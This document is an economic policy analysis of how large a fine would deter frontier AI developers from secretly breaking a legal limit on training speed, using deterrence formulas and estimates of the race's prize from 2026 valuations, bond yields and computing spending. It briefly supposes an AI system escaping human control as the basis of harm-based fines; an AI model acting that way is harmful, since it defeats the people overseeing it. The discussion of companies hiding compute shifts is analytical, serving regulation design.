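# What AI developers think winning the race is worth, and whether a fine could exceed it

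## The deterrence rule and the quantities it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies with the best chance of building it are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models and in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A company that expects an enormous reward for building it first has a strong reason to hurry, and a government that worries about the dangers may have an equally strong reason to slow it down. Whether a legal limit could hold such a company back depends partly on politics and inspection. It also depends on whether the expected penalty for breaking the limit exceeds the expected gain, a rule of deterrence that philosophers and economists worked out long before there were AI companies.

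A law might cap the size of a single training run, or the share of computing power that goes to research that makes models more capable. It might also restrict research that AI systems carry out themselves, which matters more as the systems improve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the race, divides a developer's computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. All three use the same chips, so a company could break a limit on research by quietly moving machines between them.

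On September 29, 2026, the five companies above and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main American agreement of that year. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, contains no penalties and no limit on speed. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. If a binding speed limit did exist and a frontier developer considered secretly breaking it, how large a fine would deter it?

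### The rule and its two forms

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham required that a punishment outweigh the profit of the offence and grow larger as it becomes less certain. *The Rationale of Punishment*, another of his works, gives the example of a crime that brings in £10 and has a one in two chance of being punished. A £10 penalty then deters the offender only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the penalty has to rise to £20.

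The economist Gary Becker turned the idea into algebra. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats the offender as someone who compares expected returns, like any other investor. Write G for the gain from a violation, F for the fine and p for the punishment probability, which is the chance that the authorities detect the violation, prove it and punish it while they still can. In Becker's version the offender keeps the gain whatever happens and pays the fine with probability p. The violation is worth G − pF in expectation, and it stops paying once

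F ≥ G/p.

With a gain of 100 and a punishment probability of 0.2, the required fine, meaning the smallest one that makes the violation unprofitable in expectation, is 500. (At exactly 500 the company is indifferent, so a regulator would want slightly more.)

Things change if the authorities can also take the gain away. The violator then enjoys G only if it escapes, the violation is worth (1 − p)G − pF, and the condition becomes

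F ≥ G(1 − p)/p.

With the same numbers, this formula gives a fine of 400. The company has a 0.8 chance of keeping 100, worth 80 on average, and a 0.2 chance of paying 400, which costs 80 on average. Being caught costs it 500 under either formula, but here 100 of that is the forfeited gain.

| Punishment probability | Required fine if the violator keeps a gain of 100 | Required fine if the violator loses it |
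|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

Which column applies depends on whether the cheater keeps the gain after being caught. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives both conditions for suppliers that may lie about the goods they ship. By the time anyone proves the lie, the counterfeit part is often already installed and paid for, so Cochinescu recommends designing for the higher figure as a precaution. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing a contractor that fine-tunes a language model for a client, uses the lower figure because it assumes that a contractor caught cheating gets nothing. If the auditor re-runs 10 of 200 records at random and the contractor has falsified one of them, the chance of discovery is 5 percent and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. If the contractor has falsified ten, the penalty only needs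 to exceed about 1.45 times the gain.

A client can withhold payment, but a government that uncovers an illegal training run would find the proceeds much harder to recover. It could order the company to delete the model, but the engineers would remember what had worked, the company might already have used the model to speed up its next project, and no court can give a rival back a few months' lead. The company would probably lose part of the gain and keep the rest. If it loses a fraction s of the gain when caught, the required fine is G(1 − ps)/p, which is 450 in the running example when s is one half. The figure of 500, which assumes the company keeps the whole gain, looks like the right one to plan with. When detection is unlikely, the choice of assumption hardly matters, as the bottom row of the table shows.

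Bentham gave two reasons to raise the fine further. He wanted a penalty to be heavier if it comes late. For a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a fine three years away has to be a third larger to deter as much. He also wanted the penalty to cover similar offences that the offender had probably got away with. This applies to illicit research, which a company could do every day for months while leaving evidence of only one week.

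Wrong verdicts also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field for an economics dictionary, that acquitting the guilty lowers the expected penalty for a violation, while convicting the innocent reduces the benefit of obeying. Suppose inspectors investigate obedient and disobedient companies equally often and reach the wrong verdict on one in ten of each. The fine needed to deter a violation then rises from 500 to 625.

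The formulas also assume that the company is risk-neutral. Becker showed that raising the chance of conviction by a given percentage deters offenders who like risk more than raising the fine by the same percentage, while for risk-averse offenders raising the fine deters more. Founders who have staked everything on a venture that is unlikely to succeed may well like risk, in which case a fine would not stop them if the expected penalty only equalled the expected gain.

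### Gain or harm

All of this ties the fine to the offender's gain, but much of the modern theory starts from the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's survey, the optimal fine for a fixed chance of detection is the harm divided by that chance. Someone who faces this fine will offend if and only if the gain exceeds the harm, which economists regard as the ideal outcome for many rules. A delivery firm that blocks a lane, pays for the obstruction and still profits has arguably done society no net harm. The approach extends to acts that are dangerous but have not yet hurt anyone, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank or carrying out an illegal training run. The sanction for these acts matches the expected harm.

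A harm-based fine for breaking a training limit, however, works as a price. Suppose the regulator puts the expected harm of a forbidden run at 60. With a punishment probability of 0.2, the fine is 300 and its expected cost to the developer is 60. A developer that stands to gain 100 will go ahead, for an expected profit of 40. Under the harm-based theory this outcome is acceptable, because the gain exceeds the harm. But for a legislature that meant the limit to be absolute, the law has failed, because the legislature had already decided that no company's profit could justify the risk. To enforce such a limit, the expected fine must exceed the developer's gain, which here means a fine above 500. Becker's framework also recommends penalties high enough to eliminate an offence if every instance does more harm than it brings gain and enforcement costs nothing.

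The damage from an AI system that escaped human control could far exceed any company's profit, so a fine based on expected harm might be more than enough to deter developers if regulators could agree on that harm. But the estimate needs a probability of catastrophe, and informed people differ enormously about that. Gan reports results for both 75 and 25 percent at full speed, and offers them as scenarios rather than estimates. A regulator who settled on a very low probability would set a fine that a developer could treat as a cost of doing business.

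Gain-based fines, however, can fail to deter if a court underestimates the gain even slightly. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) give the example of a court that estimates a $1,000 gain at $950. The offender keeps $50 after paying the fine, and so still has an incentive to offend, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. In another example, with a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100, errors of at most $1 in measuring either quantity reduce social welfare by 32 percent when liability is based on gain and by less than 1 percent when it is based on harm.

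Much of that result comes from setting liability exactly equal to the estimated gain, so that any underestimate makes the fine too small to deter. A regulator can add a margin for error. The margin does harm if courts sometimes convict innocent companies, but it can't discourage worthwhile violations, because under an absolute limit there are none. The objection does show that a fine based on a middling estimate of the gain will fail about as often as the estimate is too low, so the regulator needs to use the upper end of the plausible range.

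### What a violation is worth

The prize is the extra value, in present dollars, that a company expects if it ends up leading in transformative AI. Breaking the limit improves a company's chance of winning, but the company might have won anyway and may still lose. G in the formula should therefore be less than the whole prize.

If the prize is 1,000 and secret training would raise a developer's chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent, the gain is a tenth of the prize, or 100. At a punishment probability of 0.2, the required fine is again 500, or half the prize. In general, the required fine is the prize multiplied by the rise in the chance of winning and divided by the punishment probability. It exceeds the prize whenever that rise is greater than the punishment probability, for instance a rise of 30 percentage points against a punishment probability of 0.2.

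Arriving sooner can also be worth something even if it doesn't change the odds of winning. In Gan's model, every lab that survives the race keeps an enterprise value, the winner collects a prize on top, and each lab discounts the total according to its own date of arrival. At the assumed discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, arriving six months early makes the total worth about 1.5 percent more. If the developer from the example has a continuing business value of 200, apart from its chance at the prize, it expects 600 in all after the violation, and the six months add about 9.

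That is small compared with the 100 that comes from better odds. Gan's own contest model has a similar imbalance. When three labs are level, the improved chance of winning makes up ten-elevenths of what a lab gains from arriving a month earlier, before accounting for any added danger. Gan fitted the model to an assumed speed of racing, so the proportion is illustrative, but it suggests that estimation should focus on the improved chance of winning.

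The gain from violation is the expected value of breaking the rule minus the expected value of keeping it, before any penalty. The cost of concealment and the developer's own share of any extra danger both reduce this gain. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab wipes out every lab's stake, but a lab that speeds up bears only part of the risk it adds, so the deduction for danger is smaller than the public would like.

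The remaining unknowns are the size of the prize, how much a violation raises the chance of winning it, and the probability of punishment. The required fine is proportional to the first two, so a tenfold error in estimating the prize produces a tenfold error in the fine. Better enforcement can offset only part of a large increase in the required fine. If the violator keeps its gain and the probability of punishment starts at 0.2, even making punishment certain would reduce the required fine only to a fifth. Whether any company could pay that much is a separate question.

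### Why belief is what counts

A fine deters only by influencing a decision that people make beforehand, based on what they believe at the time. Bentham recognized this in *The Rationale of Punishment*, where he includes in the profit of a crime "every advantage real or apparent" that moved the offender to commit it.

Suppose that leadership in transformative AI will turn out to be worth 100, because competition drives prices down, but a developer's directors are convinced it is worth 10,000. If a violation improves their odds of winning by ten percentage points and the probability of punishment is 0.2, a fine based on the true value would be 50. The directors would willingly pay that, since given what they believe, it would take a fine of 5,000 to stop them. They might regret the violation later, but by then they would have carried out the forbidden training run. A much smaller fine would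 deter a company that thought leadership was worth little.

The gain also doesn't have to be money. Becker defines the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", and for some AI companies the psychic part could be large. It might include a place in history, or the conviction that the world will be safer if they win the race before a less careful rival does. Gan notes the industry's objection that a lab which slows down may lose its lead to a competitor. A leader who sees that outcome as a danger to everyone, not only as lost business, will accept a larger fine to avoid it than the company's accounts would suggest.

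The same reasoning applies to the odds of winning and the odds of punishment. Bentham observed in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that the profit of an offence usually seems more certain to the offender than the punishment does. An inspectorate whose excellent methods are unknown to developers will catch violators without deterring them. Developers also differ in their estimates, and a single secret violation is enough to defeat an absolute limit, so a uniform fine has to be large enough to deter the most optimistic developer under the rule. A fine based on the average expert estimate of AI's value could be much too small.

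Regulators cannot observe these beliefs directly. Share prices, spending and public statements give some evidence of them, but each is distorted in its own way. A share price, for example, reflects what investors think the company is worth, and investors would not be the ones deciding whether to break the limit.

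## Estimating the prize from what investors pay

An investor who buys shares in a frontier developer is buying part of an ordinary business that sells AI services and a chance at the prize. The share price covers both, so to estimate the prize, a regulator has to look up what the companies are worth and then subtract the value of the ordinary business, which is much harder.

### Current valuations and revenues

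Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On November 19, its first day of trading, the stock closed at $97.17, for a value of roughly $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). On December 4 the shares were 45 percent above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That is about $120 a share, or $2.16 trillion for the whole company.

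Published values for Anthropic differ because outlets count the shares differently. On December 3, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave a value of nearly $2.2 trillion, while *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, gave $1.57 trillion at almost the same share price. Dividing value by price gives about 18 billion shares for the French report and 13 billion for the Chinese one. The higher number matches the "fully diluted" count, which includes shares the company will have to issue to holders of options and similar claims. The lower number apparently leaves these out. The higher number is the right one here because those holders would share in any prize.

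OpenAI is still private, so its value is estimated from funding rounds. In October it lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion (Young, 2026, *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*). It then raised $11 billion at the lower valuation, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). But Forlini writes that in early December it was still struggling to complete a $20 billion round. The $1.25 trillion figure is therefore a slightly high estimate, since some investors have paid that price but others have evidently declined to.

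The third contender, xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June at $1.77 trillion. SpaceX ended its first day at $2.1 trillion and had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by November 19. When the two companies merged, xAI accounted for $250 billion of a combined $1.25 trillion, according to *Anthropic*, an analyst's note by Rolfes (2026) for the data company PitchBook. If xAI still made up a fifth of SpaceX, it would be worth about $390 billion, but that is a guess. The value investors place on AI at Google and Meta is even harder to estimate, because so much of their income comes from search and social media.

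These figures have risen very fast. In December 2025 Anthropic had a valuation of $183 billion, as Fortune (2026) recalled, and in late May 2026 it raised money at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The December 2026 price is nearly twelve times the valuation of a year earlier. Much of the rise may have little to do with transformative AI, because sales grew quickly too. Rolfes puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May, about a fivefold increase, and the valuation also rose about fivefold. (Private valuations can be months old, so the match is loose.)

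Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure works out to about $44 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had not changed in two months and was about 20 percent below what the company had expected.

| Company | Value | Annual revenue | Value divided by revenue |
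|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the offer price | $1.49 trillion | $44 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, December 4 | $2.16 trillion | $44 billion | 49 |
| OpenAI, November funding | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| xAI, at the value set in the merger | $250 billion | $3.2 billion (estimate) | 78 |

The ratios aren't quite comparable. Anthropic's revenue figure is a nine-month average, and its sales rose throughout that period, so a current figure would lower its ratio, perhaps by a lot. Anthropic also counts everything that customers pay through cloud resellers, including the resellers' cut. OpenAI adds up its subscription income and then projects a year of usage from recent data, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). xAI's ratio uses an outside estimate of its sales.

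### Splitting the price into a business and a prize

Write V for a company's value, B for its continuing business value, q for its chance of winning and P for the prize. Then

V = B + qP.

Anthropic's value at the offer price is $1.5 trillion. If investors gave it a one-in-three chance of winning, that value is the sum of its business and a third of the prize. If the prize is three times as large as the business, a third of the prize equals the business, so each is worth $0.75 trillion and the whole prize is worth $2.25 trillion. If the prize is ten times as large as the business, a third of it is worth about 3.33 times the business, and the whole company is worth about 4.33 times the business. The business is then worth about $0.35 trillion and the prize about $3.5 trillion.

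| Prize compared with business | Business and prize if V is $1.5 trillion | Business and prize if V is $2.16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $1.13 trillion and $1.13 trillion | $1.62 trillion and $1.62 trillion |
| 3 times | $0.75 trillion and $2.25 trillion | $1.08 trillion and $3.24 trillion |
| 10 times | $0.35 trillion and $3.5 trillion | $0.50 trillion and $5.0 trillion |
| Business worth nothing | $0 and $4.5 trillion | $0 and $6.5 trillion |

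Every row fits the share price equally well, because the price is only one number and the equation has three unknowns. Changing the odds widens the range further. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth ten times as much as the business would imply that the business is worth $0.75 trillion and the prize $7.5 trillion.

The estimate also depends heavily on which day's share price is used. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic ended its first week of trading at $88.91 a share, which valued it at $1.6 trillion. If the business is worth $0.75 trillion without the prize and has a one-in-three chance of winning it, the implied prize was about $2.6 trillion that day and $4.2 trillion two weeks later. Probably no one learned enough about transformative AI in those two weeks to justify the difference.

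### What the business might be worth without the prize

The split would be easier if analysts could value the business on its own from its sales and costs. Rolfes tried something close to this in June by estimating what Anthropic would have to earn to justify $965 billion. Assuming that shareholders demand a 12 percent annual return and that cash flow eventually grows at 3 percent a year, Rolfes found that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion in free cash flow (cash left after costs, taxes and investment) in 2030. That implies revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, roughly seven to nine times the $50 billion base that Rolfes starts from, a pace of growth no software company has sustained at such a size.

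Rolfes also gives three scenarios. The middle one, with 2030 revenue of $250 billion to $350 billion, puts Anthropic's value at $550 billion to $875 billion. The optimistic one puts it at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, and the pessimistic one at $180 billion to $290 billion. All three end with the company growing at an ordinary 3 percent, so they can roughly stand in for B. Subtracting the middle range from $2.16 trillion leaves $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion for the chance at the prize. If that chance is one in three, the prize would be $3.9 trillion to $4.8 trillion. The optimistic scenario implies a prize of $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion, and the pessimistic one nearly $6 trillion.

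Later results give the middle scenario some support. Rolfes treats computing cost as the main test, and expected Anthropic to spend 56 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. Dina reports that in the third quarter, after a discount from one supplier had ended, Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, or 58 cents of computing per dollar of revenue. The estimates predate the share sale, which brought the company about $118 billion in cash. That money belongs to the business and should be subtracted from the implied prize, but it is only about 5 percent of the December value.

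A more basic difficulty is that the business and the prize overlap. Anthropic may be able to multiply its revenue by seven only if its models stay at the front. If so, even the middling scenario includes some of the reward for winning. A developer that drops out of the race could also be worth less than any of these scenarios suggest. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and might have to keep paying for capacity it could no longer fill.

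Comparisons with other companies are of limited help in estimating the prize. In June investors were paying 24.8 times annualized revenue for Databricks, a data-software company that nobody expects to build transformative AI first, and only 20.5 times for Anthropic. Someone who believed in Anthropic's growth could have defended its price without assuming any prize. But Rolfes's table also includes SSI, or Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. Almost all of that must be payment for a chance at something very large (or for a team that a bigger company might buy). Investors will evidently pay for the prize on its own, but we can't infer from the price how large they think it is, because $32 billion could be the value of a 1 percent chance at $3.2 trillion or a 0.1 percent chance at $32 trillion.

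### Why the market's estimate could be wrong

Suppose the winner will receive $10 trillion in ten years. That is worth $3.2 trillion today at a discount rate of 12 percent, and $6.1 trillion at 5 percent. A founder who cares more about who ends up controlling the technology than about this decade's returns might well use the lower rate, and so value the prize at nearly twice what investors do. The rate also affects the value of the ordinary business. If shareholders demanded 10 percent instead of 12, the cash flows that justify $965 billion in Rolfes's calculation would justify about $1.33 trillion. Part of the share price that seems to reflect the prize may therefore reflect only a low discount rate.

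Even using a single discount rate for a risky company, the usual practice, is doubtful here. If transformative AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter less to shareholders when the profits arrive, so they should pay less for the shares now. If it instead destroys the value of their labor, shares in the winner act as insurance, and they should pay more. Investors who expect the same profits could therefore still disagree about the price.

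Investors also have to guess what governments will do. If they see a one-in-four chance that a law will tax away or forbid the prize, they will pay for only three quarters of it, and a developer that is confident of evading the law stands to gain a third more than the price suggests. Share prices are also hard to use for setting a fine because announcing a severe and credible fine would change them. According to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic asks buyers in its prospectus not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms" and says that it will balance profit against the public good. Shareholders may therefore expect to receive only part of the prize, which would lower the share price without making victory any less attractive to the people who run the company.

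One analyst's list of risks for Anthropic included the end of humanity. Shares would be worthless in that event, so investors should pay less for them now. If investors put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent, they should pay only 80 percent of what the shares would be worth if the company survives. For a company that survives, both the business and the prize are then a quarter larger than an estimate based on the share price. Whether a regulator should add that quarter back depends on what the developer's directors believe, because directors who share the investors' fears will make the same deduction when they consider a violation.

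A bubble would push the estimate the other way. Anthropic's public offering covered only about 6 percent of its shares, so a small group of eager buyers set the price for the rest. The market was even thinner in July. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that private trades that month implied a value of $1.2 trillion, but almost nobody would sell. Seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the offer price, and firms that sell computing equipment have reasons besides profit on the shares to keep a large AI developer well funded. Any overpricing has a large effect on the estimate of the prize. If Anthropic's shares are really worth a third less than their December price, and the business is worth $0.75 trillion, the implied prize falls by half, from $4.2 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

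Insiders may expect far more than the market does, even though they sold shares at $83. Anthropic issued new shares amounting to roughly 8 percent of the company in return for $118 billion. Suppose the founders privately thought it was worth $10 trillion before the sale. They would still come out ahead if the money raised that value by more than about $870 billion, and founders who think they are short of computing power in a race for an enormous prize could easily believe that it would. The seven co-founders themselves offered only 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion. Early employees sold far more, $25 billion of stock by Dina's account, but people whose whole wealth is in one company have good reason to sell some of it even when they think the price is low.

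### Evidence from interest rates

Economists have also looked for signs of transformative AI in the bond market, which reflects expectations about the whole economy. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the reasoning in a January 2023 essay and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in a few years have little reason to save. They will lend less and borrow more, which raises the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Belief in transformative AI should therefore raise long-term real rates whether investors expect it to go well or badly.

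In its simplest form the theory gives the real rate as

r = ρ + m + θg.

Here ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of a fatal catastrophe, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent, no risk of catastrophe and θ equal to 1, the real rate is 3 percent. If expected growth is 10 percent instead, the real rate is 11 percent. With growth at 2 percent and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction, it is 8 percent.

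Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the theory requires. When their essay appeared, thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded only about 1.5 percent. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or fatal, in the next thirty years. The yield was about a percentage point higher in 2025, but government borrowing and central bank policy also affect it, so the increase is weak evidence that investors have changed their minds about AI.

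Low yields can show that investors aren't confident transformative AI is coming, but investors could still think there is a substantial chance of it. If everyone were sure that growth would be 2 percent for twenty years and then jump to 20 percent, the formula would give a thirty-year real yield of about 9 percent. If investors thought the jump only 10 percent likely and otherwise expected growth to stay at 2 percent, the yield would be about 3.3 percent, against 3 percent with no chance of a jump. Ordinary movements in the bond market would easily hide a difference that small. Yet a 10 percent chance of transformative AI could add a great deal to the share price of the company most likely to build it.

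*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, avoids the problem of interpreting the level of yields by examining how US bond yields changed around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell and stayed lower for weeks, both for corporate bonds and for government bonds with and without inflation protection. In the paper's model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, came to think extreme outcomes less likely, or both. Greater uncertainty about growth did not appear to explain the fall.

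This counts against the idea that bond investors in those years were steadily coming to expect transformative AI. It is less informative about the present, because the last of the releases came when Anthropic's annualized revenue was still around $1 billion. The study also covers only a modest number of releases, and other economic news in the following weeks could have moved yields. Bond yields respond to growth in the whole economy, whereas the prize is one company's profit. A developer could make an enormous profit while real interest rates hardly moved if it took a large part of its rivals' existing business, or replaced many workers without making the economy grow much faster.

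### What a share price can and cannot limit

Share prices do set a ceiling on how large investors can believe the prize is. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so B can't be negative and the prize can't exceed V/q. For Anthropic in December, the ceiling is $6.5 trillion if its chance of winning is one in three, and $21.6 trillion if it is one in ten.

Adding up the valuations of several companies makes the estimate depend less on the odds given to any one of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are together worth about $3.8 trillion, using the guess of $390 billion for xAI. If the prize is the same whoever wins it, and investors give the three a combined 60 percent chance of winning, the prize is at most $6.3 trillion. If the three have only a 40 percent chance because Google, Meta and Chinese developers are stronger, the maximum rises to $9.5 trillion.

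These ceilings apply to the prize minus the cost of competing for it. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, and its investors presumably expect more losses before anyone wins. If they expect to spend $500 billion in present dollars for a one-in-three chance, the prize must be worth $1.5 trillion more than the figure calculated from the share price alone. A developer that has already spent the money would use the larger figure when deciding whether to break a rule.

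The same reasoning limits how much investors would think a developer gains from a violation. In the earlier example, where the developer's chance of winning rises from 30 to 40 percent, the prize is at most V divided by 0.3, and the gain is a tenth of the prize. The gain is therefore at most a third of the company's value, or $720 billion for Anthropic in December, before any allowance for money still to be spent on the race. This limit doesn't apply if the people making the decision disagree with the market. If directors privately believe the prize is worth $20 trillion, the same ten percentage points are worth $2 trillion to them, almost as much as investors would pay for the entire company.

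## Estimating the prize from what developers spend

The money committed to the race by the people who would decide whether to break a limit is also some evidence of how much they value winning. As with share prices, an estimate has to subtract the part that belongs to the ordinary business, because a data center also serves paying customers. Companies also announce a good deal of spending that they have not yet committed to.

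### Signed contracts and announced plans

Anthropic has published the most detail, because it had to file a prospectus before selling shares. In November it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

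Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Under its contract with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, about $45 billion in all, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could therefore end that contract for about $3.75 billion.

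OpenAI's figures come from investor presentations and disclosed contracts. In February it set a target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. By July the forecast had reached $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. An OpenAI presentation from the same month gave $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, but Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure than the February one.

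OpenAI's known contracts come to about $240 billion less than its planned spending. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimates that the contracts will cost OpenAI $614 billion through 2030 if every project runs to schedule, as 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The largest are with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and some of that money is due after 2030.

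The larger technology companies report capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720 billion to $740 billion. The companies' guidance for 2027 gives no figures, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a combined trillion dollars.

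SpaceX's AI division, which contains xAI, spent $16.44 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX as a whole spent $48.07 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to 黄's *SpaceX越来越像一家AI算力公司* (2026). If the AI division's share of SpaceX's spending was the same all year, and its fourth quarter matches its third, it will spend about $57 billion in 2026. SpaceX plans another large expansion in 2027.

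Alphabet has also signed $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations for future years. Meta has signed more than $800 billion. With Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, the total passes $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg tally in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). That total includes some consumer hardware and content licences, and some of the payments stretch over 30 years.

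Adding all these numbers together would count some spending more than once. When Anthropic reserves capacity from Google and Google orders chips to provide it, the same chips can appear in Anthropic's obligations, then in Google's purchase commitments, and finally in Google's capital expenditure. An estimate for the whole industry should count each data center once, most simply by using the capital expenditure of the companies that own the data centers.

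### What spending implies about the prize

Suppose a developer spends I on computing power. It expects sales from that capacity, after running costs, to be worth R in present dollars, and it expects the spending to add q to its chance of winning a prize P. If the spending makes sense to the developer, then

qP + R ≥ I,

and so the prize must be at least (I − R)/q.

OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, even though it projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If sales after 2030 only cover costs after 2030, only the prize can justify the $278 billion shortfall. If that money raises OpenAI's chance of winning from zero to one in three, OpenAI must think the prize is worth at least $834 billion. If it raises the chance to only one in ten, the minimum is $2.78 trillion. But start-ups commonly lose money for years in the hope of ordinary profits later.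 If OpenAI expects such profits to repay the shortfall, the minimum falls to zero.

We can infer even less about the prize from Anthropic's contracts, despite their size. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. If that is still the policy, Anthropic expects ordinary sales to pay for nearly everything it has signed, and a company that didn't believe in the prize might have signed the same contracts.

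### The contest version

The inequality gives only a minimum for the prize, because a company that would have spent ten times as much also satisfies it. To estimate the prize itself, we need a model of how rivals push up each other's spending. Economists often use the Tullock contest, which works like a raffle in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending and nobody gets their money back.

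Let x be one company's spending and X the total. The company's expected profit is Px/X − x. It keeps adding money until one more dollar would raise its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when

P(X − x)/X² = 1.

If there are N equal contestants, each spends X/N, and the condition becomes

X = P(N − 1)/N.

The prize is therefore total spending multiplied by N/(N − 1). Four companies competing for a prize of 100 would spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. Each would win 25 on average, for an average profit of 6.25. Five companies would spend 80 in total.

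For AI, the calculation starts with capital expenditure of about $790 billion in 2026 (the four large companies plus SpaceX's AI division). If the same companies spend $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030 and the race then ends, all this spending is worth about $3.8 trillion today at a discount rate of 12 percent. Including Amazon's spending outside its cloud business makes this figure too high, but leaving out Oracle partly offsets that error. Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion this fiscal year, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*.

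Only the part of I that ordinary revenue won't repay should count. OpenAI's projected shortfall is about a third of its projected computing bill. Lacking a better figure, this estimate assumes the same proportion for the whole industry, which reduces I to about $1.27 trillion. With five developers in the race (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), the prize is 1.27 × 5/4, or about $1.6 trillion. If only four of them have a real chance, the prize is 1.27 × 4/3, or about $1.7 trillion.

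| Share of spending that ordinary revenue won't repay | Unrepaid spending | Prize with four rivals | Prize with five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $0.38 trillion | $0.51 trillion | $0.48 trillion |
| One third | $1.27 trillion | $1.69 trillion | $1.58 trillion |
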